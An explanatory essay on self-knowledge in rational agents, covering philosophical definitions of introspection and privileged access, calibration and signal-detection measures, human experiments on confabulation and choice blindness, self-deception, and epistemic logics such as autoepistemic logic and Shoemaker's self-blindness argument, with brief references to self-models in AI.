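# Self-knowledge in ideal rational agents and self-models in self-improving AI

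## What introspection, self-models and ideal rationality are

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought it markedly different from knowledge of the outside world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), though they agree on little about what the difference is. Epistemologists and logicians study how much self-knowledge a perfectly rational agent would have. The question also has practical importance in AI research, because a system needs some account of what it is and how well it works in order to improve itself.

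Suppose a program that approves or rejects delivery plans can read all of its own code and memory. It rejects any plan that it estimates would run more than thirty minutes late. After it rejects one, an operator asks why, whether it will reject the next plan, and how often its rejections are mistaken.

An easier question than these is what the program's estimate is right now. The program looks up the number, 42, and reports it. Knowing its present states is nearly trivial for a program with full access to its memory, at least where a state is stored in one labelled place.

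Asking why the program rejected the plan means asking what caused its judgement. The answer "42 is more than 30" is true but explains little. The operator wants to know whether the rain forecast, the closed bridge or the driver's record made the estimate so high. To answer that, the program must work out what the estimate would have been with one of those inputs changed. A complete log of the computation lists every step but doesn't show which ones made the difference.

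The program's future behaviour, such as whether it will reject the next plan, depends on a plan it has not yet received and on whether anyone changes the code in the meantime. Reading the code cannot show how reliable the program is, because an error is a mismatch between its estimate and the actual traffic. Nobody carries out rejected plans, so the program gets no data on which of them would have arrived on time.

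These four objects of self-knowledge call for different evidence, so an agent can do well on one and badly on another. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have remarkably poor knowledge of the causes of their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that they still allowed that people know their attitudes and present sensations with "near certainty". Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* describes a small artificial system with a different profile of self-knowledge, which Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans built in 2010 from two neural networks. A detecting network learns to tell whether a stimulus is present. A betting network compares the detector's input with its output and uses the pattern of mismatch to place a high or low wager on the answer being right. The betting network tracks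 the detector's reliability trial by trial but does not explain why the detector answered as it did.

### A broad definition of introspection and an objection to it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, philosophers agree that an introspective process must at least yield judgements only about one's own mind, and about what is going on in it now or very nearly now. The restriction to the present excludes future behaviour and feelings, so a voter cannot know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November. Philosophers disagree about whether the access must be direct, whether it must detect a state that already existed, and whether it takes effort.

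In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023) give a definition of introspection meant to also fit animals, aliens and machines. On their view, a cognitive system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use that information to guide its current behaviour, which they call "online behavioural control". Someone who notices a strong urge to start an argument, and so leaves the room, is introspecting in this sense. The system need not recognise the states as mental. It also needs no special inner faculty, so a person who works out her own feelings by the same rules of thumb she applies to her friends is still introspecting.

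They keep the definition broad because a richer one might carry over assumptions from the human case. They start from a "minimal mind", which has sensors, effectors, beliefs and desires but no introspection, and ask what device an engineer might add to make it introspect. The device may be direct, like a mercury thermometer, or indirect, like a weather app that shows the outside temperature after many intermediate steps. Its output may resemble a sensation or a fully conceptual belief. The wider system may be able to retrain and redirect the device, or may be unable to change it, just as people cannot stop seeing many visual illusions. Theories of human introspection cover only some of these possible designs. One design they leave out is a creature that cannot detect its emotions directly, but has a hidden subsystem that watches for signs of anger, such as a raised voice and rapid gestures,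 and makes the creature see the color red.

Each device also has a repertoire, the set of distinctions it draws among inner states and the ways it characterises them. People do not seem able to introspect how much energy a thought uses or when they formed a belief, whereas even an ordinary computer tracks its memory use and the time of each change to a file. A system may also have one device or many, coordinated or not. Kammerer and Frankish report a suggestion that artificial systems vulnerable to attack may do better with several independent monitors on the same processes, which a brain has less need for.

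Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, replies that all this is too general to be a subject of research. He compares it with a "science of Tuesdays", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Things that happen on Tuesdays form no natural class, so studying a hundred of them teaches nothing about the next. To show that the definition has the same fault, Stoljar keeps its wording but swaps the target, defining "bistrospection" as any process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Nobody would set up a research programme on what all cases of bistrospection have in common, since they include both a person searching a phone for somewhere to eat and aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel cache.

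Kammerer and Frankish argue that their definition excludes a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain images, because with present technology this method would not usually supply information for online control. Stoljar finds this baffling. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, and a scientist could likewise study her own unconscious states and act on the findings. The definition would count her as introspecting, however unusual she was. Stoljar proposes requiring that the states be conscious and that the process be distinctive, meaning different from the perception and inference by which people learn about each other's minds.

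The scientist with her scanner is a marginal case among people but close to the normal case among machines. A program that monitors its own memory can get its readings almost instantly and act on them at once, so the appeal to present technology excludes very little. That favours Stoljar's demand for some restriction. But his limit to conscious states fits machines badly, because we would have to settle whether a program is conscious before we could tell whether it introspects. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) avoids that difficulty by referring to "internal states" instead of mental states.

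For both people and programs, introspection can be defined as a process by which a system forms beliefs about its own current mental or computational states from those states themselves, rather than from watching its behaviour as an outsider would. A program introspects when it reads the number 42 out of its memory, but not when it infers from a week of rejections that its threshold must be about thirty.

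### Privileged access and self-models

A system can introspect without gaining any advantage by doing so. Privileged access is a way of learning about oneself that is more accurate or requires fewer resources than what an equally capable outsider could use. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* mentions that the philosopher William Alston counted well over a dozen senses of the phrase in 1971.

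Researchers disagree about whether a language model must know its own states better than an outsider could for its self-reports to count as introspection. For Comșa and Shanahan, a model's report about itself is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with the following example. An experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly reports a fever. The fever caused his report through the thermometer, but he learned of it exactly as a bystander would. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Since they measure computation rather than time, having a slower machine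 doesn't put the third party at a disadvantage.

On that view, the delivery program does not introspect when it reads its memory if an engineer with a copy can read the same number just as easily. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) takes a related view, that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. It seems clearer to separate introspection from privileged access. The program introspects because it forms its belief from the state itself, but it has no privileged access because the engineer can do equally well.

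A self-model is a representation a system has of itself, which it can use to predict, explain or change what it does. It can draw on introspection or on any other source of information. Suppose the delivery program tallies its old decisions and finds that it rejects one plan in five, mostly on wet days. The tally is a useful self-model, but making it involved no introspection, since anyone with the logs could have done the same. The source code can also serve as a self-model, to the extent that the program can draw predictions from it. A self-model can affect behaviour even when it is wrong, as a man's mistaken belief that he drives well affects how he drives. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states and treating self-modelling as a separate area of study.

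By definition, introspection gives an agent knowledge only of its present states. An agent's knowledge of its future behaviour and long-run error rate has to come from a self-model, and so does much of its knowledge about causes.

### Accuracy, calibration and coverage

How good an agent's self-knowledge is depends on whether one measures accuracy, coverage or calibration. Accuracy is the share of its reports about itself that are true. Coverage is the share of the system it can report on. An agent is well calibrated if, of all the reports it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are true. Suppose a system can report on 50 of its 1,000 internal variables, states 60 per cent confidence in each report, and gets 48 right. Its accuracy is 96 per cent and its coverage is 5 per cent, but it is badly calibrated because it is right far more often than it claims.

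Philosophers draw a similar distinction between two kinds of perfect self-knowledge. An agent is infallible about its mental states if it is never wrong when it ascribes one to itself, and omniscient about them if it knows of every state it is in. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her. Kate is not infallible, because her belief is false, and not omniscient, because she doesn't know that she trusts her mother. A system can easily have one kind of perfection without the other, since it makes no false reports if it reports nothing and misses no state if it ascribes every possible state to itself. No major contemporary philosopher thinks people can introspect everything in their minds, and the early stages of vision are a standard example of what they can't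 introspect.

An agent can also trade accuracy against coverage without changing what it can detect. Signal detection theory, which Dołęga examines as a model of introspection, formalizes this. Suppose an agent has to report whether it is in some inner state and has only a noisy signal to go on. The signal follows a bell curve that has the same width whether or not the state is present, but a higher mean when it is. The distance between the two means, d′, measures the agent's sensitivity. The agent reports the state whenever the signal exceeds a criterion, c.

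If d′ is one standard deviation and the state is present half the time, an agent with its criterion midway between the means reports 69 per cent of the state's occurrences, and 69 per cent of its positive reports are true. If the criterion rises by one standard deviation, the agent reports only 31 per cent of the occurrences, but 82 per cent of its positive reports are true. The agent has only become more cautious, but anyone who looked only at the truth of its positive reports would conclude that it had come to know itself better. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) therefore calls for measures that separate a system's capacity to introspect from such response biases and from its performance on its ordinary task.

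Calibration alone is of limited use. If one in five of the delivery program's rejections is mistaken, and it attaches 80 per cent confidence to every rejection, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't indicate which rejections to reconsider. (Some philosophers instead use "calibration" for the problem of checking how reliable introspection is when there is little independent evidence to check it against.) Self-trust is an agent's belief that its present and future conclusions are true or likely to be true. It differs from calibration because an agent can have a great deal of self-trust and a poor record.

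### Ideal agents, bounded agents and norms

An ideal rational agent is a theoretical agent whose beliefs and choices meet stated norms. The usual ones are logical consistency, probabilistic coherence and maximising expected utility. Consistency rules out beliefs that cannot all be true together. Coherence requires degrees of belief to behave like probabilities, so that confidence in rain and confidence in no rain add up to 1. The norm for choice is to take the act a with the highest expected utility,

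EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is how likely the agent takes an outcome to be if it does a, and U(o) is how much it values that outcome.

None of these norms concerns the agent's own mind, but logicians have two further principles that do. Positive introspection is the principle that an agent who believes p also believes that they believe p (Bp → BBp, where B means "the agent believes that"). Negative introspection is the principle that an agent who does not believe p believes that they do not believe p (¬Bp → B¬Bp). It is disputed whether rationality requires either of them.

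A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation, so it can only approximate the norms. It can fall far short even of consistency. To check by brute force whether a set of beliefs about a hundred yes-or-no facts can all be true together, a reasoner may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion per second. Every person and every actual program is bounded, so their failures of self-knowledge may result from limited resources, without any error in reasoning.

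An agent "designed for normative reasoning" may be built to follow norms of rationality, or to reason about what ought to be done or believed. A poker program can follow norms by weighing its bets by their expected return, without any view about what anyone ought to do. A program that advises on medical ethics reasons about norms, but it might discuss duties skilfully and still hold incoherent probabilities. The question of how well an ideal agent would know itself is mainly about agents built to follow norms. Reasoning about norms matters when an agent has to judge whether its own thinking is as it should be. A seed AI would have to make that judgement repeatedly. The term is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

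## How reliable human introspection is

People know some parts of their own minds better than others. They can usually tell that they are in pain or looking at something bright red, but they are much worse at saying why they made a choice.

### Explaining one's own choices

In one experiment from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually all denied that it had affected their choice.

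In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. The experimenters had chosen some of the pairs to bring particular answers to mind. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

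Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they would apply to anyone, rather than by remembering how they chose. For example, people would attribute a preference for one pair of stockings to the quality of its knit rather than its place on the table, because position seems an implausible reason. Such theories are often right, so people can explain themselves correctly without introspection.

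Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this account by adding observers. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, and estimated how far each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated how facts of that sort would influence them. For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the observers' at 0.98. For liking, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was barely above zero, and the observers did about as badly. Making the judgements themselves gave the readers no privileged access to the causes, even where their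 estimates were right.

These findings don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that a cue might tip a choice without being its main cause. If 10 per cent of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after the cue didn't need the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation for them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective, and argues that their results may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. It also objects to the comparison with observers. Two groups can reach the same answer in different ways. When a driver brakes at a red light, she and her passenger will give the same explanation, but she may know her reason in a way that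 the passenger does not.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person attended to and when they are asked. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say each intermediate result aloud while it is in her short-term memory. A shopper who never attended to the position of the stockings can't report on it, so she may guess when asked later about her reasons. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did a task, but having to explain themselves as they worked did. Thinking aloud therefore doesn't seem to disturb thought much. But even an accurate report of each step, like the delivery program's log, doesn't show which steps affected the result.

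### Choice blindness

The stocking study could not establish which shoppers the position had influenced, so it could not prove any single answer false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the face that the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People did not detect more swaps when the two faces looked less alike.

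Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations were for real choices found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had. This is clearly confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Others cited a feature that only the face they had chosen had, so they must have kept some memory of their choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which researchers cited constantly but had stopped building on.

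The experiment shows that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker remembers making the choice. People may still remember their reasons for choices they really made, and guess only when they have no memory to draw on.

Participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. Its 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Once the experimenters had revealed the trick, participants could identify 83 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to, and they rarely mistook an ordinary trial for a swap. Their pupils, which widen with surprise,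 had also widened during swaps they did not mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the pictures they were shown.

A second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original had. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to at the time. This figure may understate how much they noticed, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had objected to. Much of the apparent blindness with distinctive photographs probably came from participants noticing swaps without reporting them, but the evidence for this is much weaker with faces.

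Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students and added a guided interview on some trials. The interviewer gave the card back face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at, how, and what happened next, but never why. Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps on trials with an interview and 33 per cent on trials without one, either when they turned the card over or in questioning afterwards. The interviewer knew which cards had been swapped, although the interview method forbids any hint about the faces.

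Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if they learn how to examine them. The detection rates support a narrower claim, that guided recall helps people remember which face they chose. A student might remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about why she chose it, and the experimenters had no independent record of how she made the decision to check her account against.

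### Errors about present experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large and lasting mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they are calm and reflecting carefully. He denies even the near certainty about present sensations that Nisbett and Wilson allowed.

Schwitzgebel's clearest example is vision. The eye resolves fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, but many people think they see a wide area, perhaps a square foot of desk, in sharp detail at any one moment. Anyone can check how narrow the sharp region is by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card must come before they can tell a jack from a queen. He suggests that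 people overlook this because they check each part of the scene by looking straight at it, find it clear, and conclude that the whole scene is clear at once.

The card test measures what people can see, which might differ from how their experience seems to them. Background knowledge could fill in detail that the eye does not supply. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and relies on what people say after practising attention to things they are not looking at. Most of those he has talked to decide that the area they see clearly is tiny and that they were wrong before. One might object that he is trusting introspection to show that introspection fails. He replies that if their revised opinion is wrong, then careful introspection has produced a gross error, which still shows that introspection fails.

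He makes a similar argument from disagreement. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week on questions that included whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and feelings that accompany it. Seventeen voted that it does and eight that it does not. Unless the two groups had very different minds, one of them was wrong about its own experience.

Schwitzgebel grants that people are rarely badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red patch at the centre of their vision, but he thinks optimists generalise from these easy cases. Emotions are harder to introspect. When his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes, he looks inward and sincerely finds no anger, but he is usually wrong, because her reading of his face is more accurate than his introspection. *Introspective Insecurity* replies that his case falls short of its aims, and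 suggests why some kinds of experience may be harder to introspect than others. Errors about the edges of vision or the feel of thinking do not show that people are also wrong about whether they have a headache, so a single verdict on introspection of present states would be misleading.

### Predicting behaviour and judging one's own accuracy

People's self-models often predict their future behaviour badly. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Nisbett and Wilson report that people who only heard a description of these experiments predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behaviour. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and the students expected 56 per cent of their fellow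 students to do so. When the sale took place, 43 per cent bought one, so the students had predicted others' behaviour more accurately than their own.

People judge their own reliability with mixed success. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977), people who said they were certain of an answer to a general-knowledge question were wrong roughly a fifth of the time. This overconfidence is strongest on hard questions, and people are often underconfident on easy ones. Still, they are usually right more often when they feel more confident, so their confidence carries some information even when it is badly calibrated.

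To measure that information, psychologists have to separate sensitivity from bias, as with any other signal. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Ann is sure of 60 of her right answers and 20 of her wrong ones, which is 80 per cent of each. Ben is sure of 45 of his right answers and 5 of his wrong ones, or 60 per cent and 20 per cent. Ann is more confident, but her confidence doesn't help distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones, because she is right 75 per cent of the time whether she feels sure or not. When Ben feels sure, he is right 90 per cent of the time. A change in bias that made Ben bolder would raise the percentages of both right and wrong answers he is sure of.

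A further complication is that right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart when the task itself is easy. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau (2012) introduced a measure called meta-d′ to allow for this. It uses the same model of noisy signals as d′, and asks how large d′ would have to be for an ideal judge, who based her confidence on the same signal as her answers, to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's real d′ gives a ratio that allows for the difficulty of the task:

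metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′.

Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an efficiency (meta-d′/d′) of 0.75, so her confidence reflects only some of the information that went into her answers. Her efficiency can exceed 1 if she keeps gathering evidence after answering.

People who are equally good at a task can differ in how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2010) adjusted a visual task so that each of 32 people got about 71 per cent of the answers right, and found that some were much better at judging their own answers than others. Bias also affects whether people say they noticed something. A reviewer of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which studies people who miss unexpected objects, concluded that yes-or-no questions can overstate how many people miss them by up to about 8 per cent.

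### Interpretation or self-monitoring

The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains errors about the self by denying that people have any special faculty for knowing their own beliefs and decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that they use the same faculty to interpret themselves as to interpret other people. It has more evidence in their own case, because it also receives their sensations, mental images and inner speech. A woman who hears herself think "I'll take the train" interprets the words as a decision, much as she would if a friend said them aloud. The interpretation is so quick that it feels like direct knowledge. If Carruthers is right, we would expect people to confabulate whenever the evidence misleads them, as the wrong photograph does.

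In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that people detect their own mental states through a separate, simple monitoring mechanism. When a person believes that it is raining, the mechanism takes that belief as input and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining", without needing a theory of how minds work. Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and they hold that people explain and predict their own behaviour using the same theory they apply to others. Their view therefore fits the stocking study as well as Carruthers's does. Their dispute with Carruthers is about how people know their present beliefs and decisions.

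If people use one mechanism to know their own minds and another to understand other people's, illness or developmental differences should sometimes impair one and spare the other. Nichols and Stich think autism is such a case, citing autistic adults who could report their own thoughts but had trouble working out what others believed. Carruthers replies that these adults understood minds well enough to interpret themselves, and that autistic children have at least as much trouble with their own past false beliefs as with other people's. But a question about a past belief also tests memory and reasoning, so failing it does not show that a child lacks a mechanism for monitoring present beliefs.

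Choice blindness experiments are good evidence that people interpret themselves when they explain their choices, but they leave open whether people can also directly detect what they currently believe. Participants seem to learn what they decided from the card in their hand, which would strongly support Carruthers. The support is weaker if many of them noticed the swap and said nothing. Even those who were fooled might have registered their choice when they made it and forgotten it a few seconds later.

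### Self-deception

Neither theory explains why so many errors flatter the person who makes them. Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection might favour self-deception because it helps people to deceive others. He and William von Hippel developed the idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A deliberate liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story, and has to hide her nervousness. If she believes the story, she has neither problem. She can deceive herself without ever learning the truth, by ending her search for information as soon as she likes what she has found.

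The main objection is that lying works well enough without self-deception. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If listeners catch so few lies, a liar gains little by fooling herself, and she is worse off whenever she acts on the false belief. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that most such studies involve strangers and low stakes, and give listeners no chance to question the speaker, so they underestimate how often people catch liars in ordinary life.

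Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested part of the theory. After people took a difficult test, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became more confident that they had done well, even in their private estimates. The experimenters also gave participants noisy feedback, which raised some people's confidence by chance, and this made them more persuasive in person. The experiment doesn't show whether natural selection favoured overconfidence because it helps people persuade others. People may also justify themselves for their own comfort, and Petitmengin and colleagues give the example of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

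### Which errors come from architecture and which from incentives

The shoppers had nothing to gain by denying that position had influenced them, except perhaps avoiding embarrassment, and the students had no reason to hide the effect of a word pair. Their errors are best explained by how the mind is built. The process that produced the choice left no record of its influences, so they had to guess. People misjudge the breadth of their clear vision for a similar reason, because the eye movements they use to check their view also hide its limits. Schwitzgebel adds that such errors persist because nobody is in a position to correct them.

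Incentives explain more of the error when people wrongly deny being angry or overestimate how generous they will be. They probably also explain part of overconfidence, since the hope of persuading others increased it in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment. But a person whose confidence depends on a noisy signal would misjudge some answers even if she didn't want to look good. In choice blindness experiments, people may know which picture they chose and misreport it only because of the pressure of the situation.

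In principle, one can separate the two sources of error by paying people for accurate reports about themselves and seeing which errors shrink. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* offered some participants a better chance in a prize draw if they picked the better-rated photograph. It found no clear effect on how many swaps they reported, but the offer gave them no reason to report one. Better incentives might reduce self-flattery in a person, or in a machine that had learned it, but they would not help a shopper report an influence she has no record of.

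## Whether rationality requires knowing one's own mind

An ideal rational agent would never run short of memory or wish to flatter itself, so it would avoid many of the errors people make about themselves. It might still be wrong about what it believes. Some models rule this out by definition. It is harder to say whether an agent could meet all the usual norms of rationality, such as consistency and coherence, without knowing its own beliefs.

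### Logics that assume self-knowledge

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) began the modern logic of knowledge. In models of this kind, an agent knows p if p is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. Positive and negative introspection can then serve as axioms, where K means "the agent knows that":

Kp → KKp and ¬Kp → K¬Kp.

Hintikka accepted the first axiom for knowledge and rejected the second. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know that it is, but she thinks she does, so she does not know that she doesn't know. This objection does not apply to the versions of the axioms about belief, and standard logics of belief include both. Crescenzi (2024) points out in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* that economists usually assume both axioms even for knowledge.

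Crescenzi gives an example, adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos, of an agent who lacks negative introspection. Bob has a smoke alarm that sounds when, and only when, there is a fire. When it sounds, he knows there is a fire, but when it is silent, he thinks there may or may not be one. He could infer that there is no fire from the fact that he doesn't know of one, since he would know if there were, but he never notices that he doesn't know. Crescenzi counts Bob as less than fully rational because the model's definition of full rationality includes negative introspection. The model does not explain how an agent would find out what it doesn't know.

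The computer scientist Robert Moore built complete self-knowledge into his autoepistemic logic (1985), which describes what an ideal agent would believe if it reasoned about its own beliefs. Let Lp mean "I believe that p", and let A be the agent's premises. A set of beliefs T is a stable expansion of A if

T = the logical consequences of A ∪ {Lp : p ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lp : p ∉ T}.

In other words, the agent believes whatever follows from its premises together with a full and correct list of what it does and doesn't believe. Suppose it starts with two sentences, "Today is Monday" and "If I don't believe that today is a holiday, the library is open". Nothing supports the claim that today is a holiday, so that claim is not in T. The agent therefore believes that it doesn't believe today is a holiday, and concludes that the library is open. It also believes that it believes today is Monday, believes that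 it has that belief, and so on without end. If it later learns that today is a holiday, it has to withdraw its conclusion about the library, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion.

Some premises have no stable expansion. An example is "If I don't believe p, then p is true" when it is the only premise. If the agent doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't, and so it must conclude p. If it does believe p, nothing supports that belief. Other premises have more than one stable expansion. "If I believe p, then p is true" has one that includes p and another that doesn't. So even a definition of perfect self-knowledge does not always determine what the agent should believe.

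### Coherence without self-knowledge

Suppose an agent's credence (degree of belief) in rain is 0.6, but it is certain that its credence is 0.9. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "it will rain and my credence in rain is 0.9", 0.4 to "it won't rain and my credence in rain is 0.9", and zero to every other possibility. These probabilities satisfy every law of probability, because the laws only constrain credences in claims that are logically related, and "it will rain" has no logical relation to "my credence in rain is 0.9". A coherent agent can therefore be as wrong about its own credences as about the height of a mountain.

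One might try to close this gap with the betting argument that philosophers use to defend coherence. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. If its credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6, it will pay $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Peter Milne argued in 1991 that the same reasoning requires an agent to be certain of its own credences. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.6, but which is certain that it is 0.9, would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if its credence is 0.9. It would lose the 99 cents because its credence is 0.6.

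An agent that is certain of something false, such as a claim about a mountain, will lose bets on it, but that does not make the agent incoherent. Milne's case differs in that a bookmaker can find the losing bet without any information about the outside world, because the price the agent would pay for a ticket on rain reveals its credence. But the agent doesn't know what price it would pay, so it cannot work out that it will lose. The bookmaker profits from information that the agent lacks, and calling the agent irrational for losing assumes that it ought to have had this information, which is the point in dispute.

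### Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence may well be true. Sydney Shoemaker used this observation to argue that rational agents must know their own beliefs. He imagined a "self-blind" agent, who has ideal rationality, full intelligence and all the necessary concepts, but no introspective access to what it believes. If such an agent is possible, introspection is an extra faculty, like eyesight, that a rational being might happen to lack. Shoemaker argued that it is impossible. Barnett (2021), in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

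1. Rationality requires an agent not to assert anything of the form "p, but I don't believe that p".
2. If rationality requires that, it also requires the agent to act just like someone who knows their own beliefs.
3. A self-blind agent does whatever rationality requires, by definition.
4. So a self-blind agent would act just like someone who knows their own beliefs.
5. It is absurd to suppose that an agent could lack self-knowledge and yet act in every way as if it had it. So there can be no self-blind agents.

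Shoemaker supports the second premise with the example of a self-blind man called George. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), George would realise that he should answer "Do you believe that p?" the same way as "Is p true?", and he can do this by thinking about the world rather than about himself. Shoemaker infers that nothing George said or did would reveal his self-blindness. He asks how, in that case, anyone can be sure that self-blindness "is not the normal condition of mankind".

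Amy Kind objects to the last step. According to Barnett, she argues that anyone who rejects behaviourism already accepts that two agents can behave alike and have different minds. Shoemaker replies that people have a capacity for self-knowledge, and that natural selection is unlikely to have produced one that made no difference to behaviour. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, Kind (2003) also argues that he conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George can learn about his beliefs from the kind of evidence that other people have about them. If that is how he avoids Moore's absurd sentences, avoiding them doesn't show that he can introspect.

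Alex Byrne and Quassim Cassam object that no agent could meet a requirement to know all its beliefs. If I must know that I believe p, then I must also believe that I believe it, know that I have that second belief, and so on forever. Barnett also rejects the requirement but doesn't rely on this objection, because it would count equally against logical requirements on belief. Every belief has infinitely many logical consequences, yet few philosophers conclude that logic has no bearing on what it is rational to believe. A weaker requirement, never to believe falsely that one lacks a belief, doesn't require any additional beliefs.

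Barnett himself argues against the second premise. In one case, George believes it will rain because of the weather forecast, but his behaviour suggests he doesn't, perhaps because he left his umbrella at home. He is taking a true-or-false test in permanent marker, and the first statement is "I, George, do not believe that it will rain". He marks it true because his only evidence about his beliefs supports it. Later he reaches "It will rain" and marks that true as well. Someone with ordinary introspection would not have marked the first statement true. George's behaviour therefore reveals his self-blindness, even though he has responded rationally to his evidence at each step.

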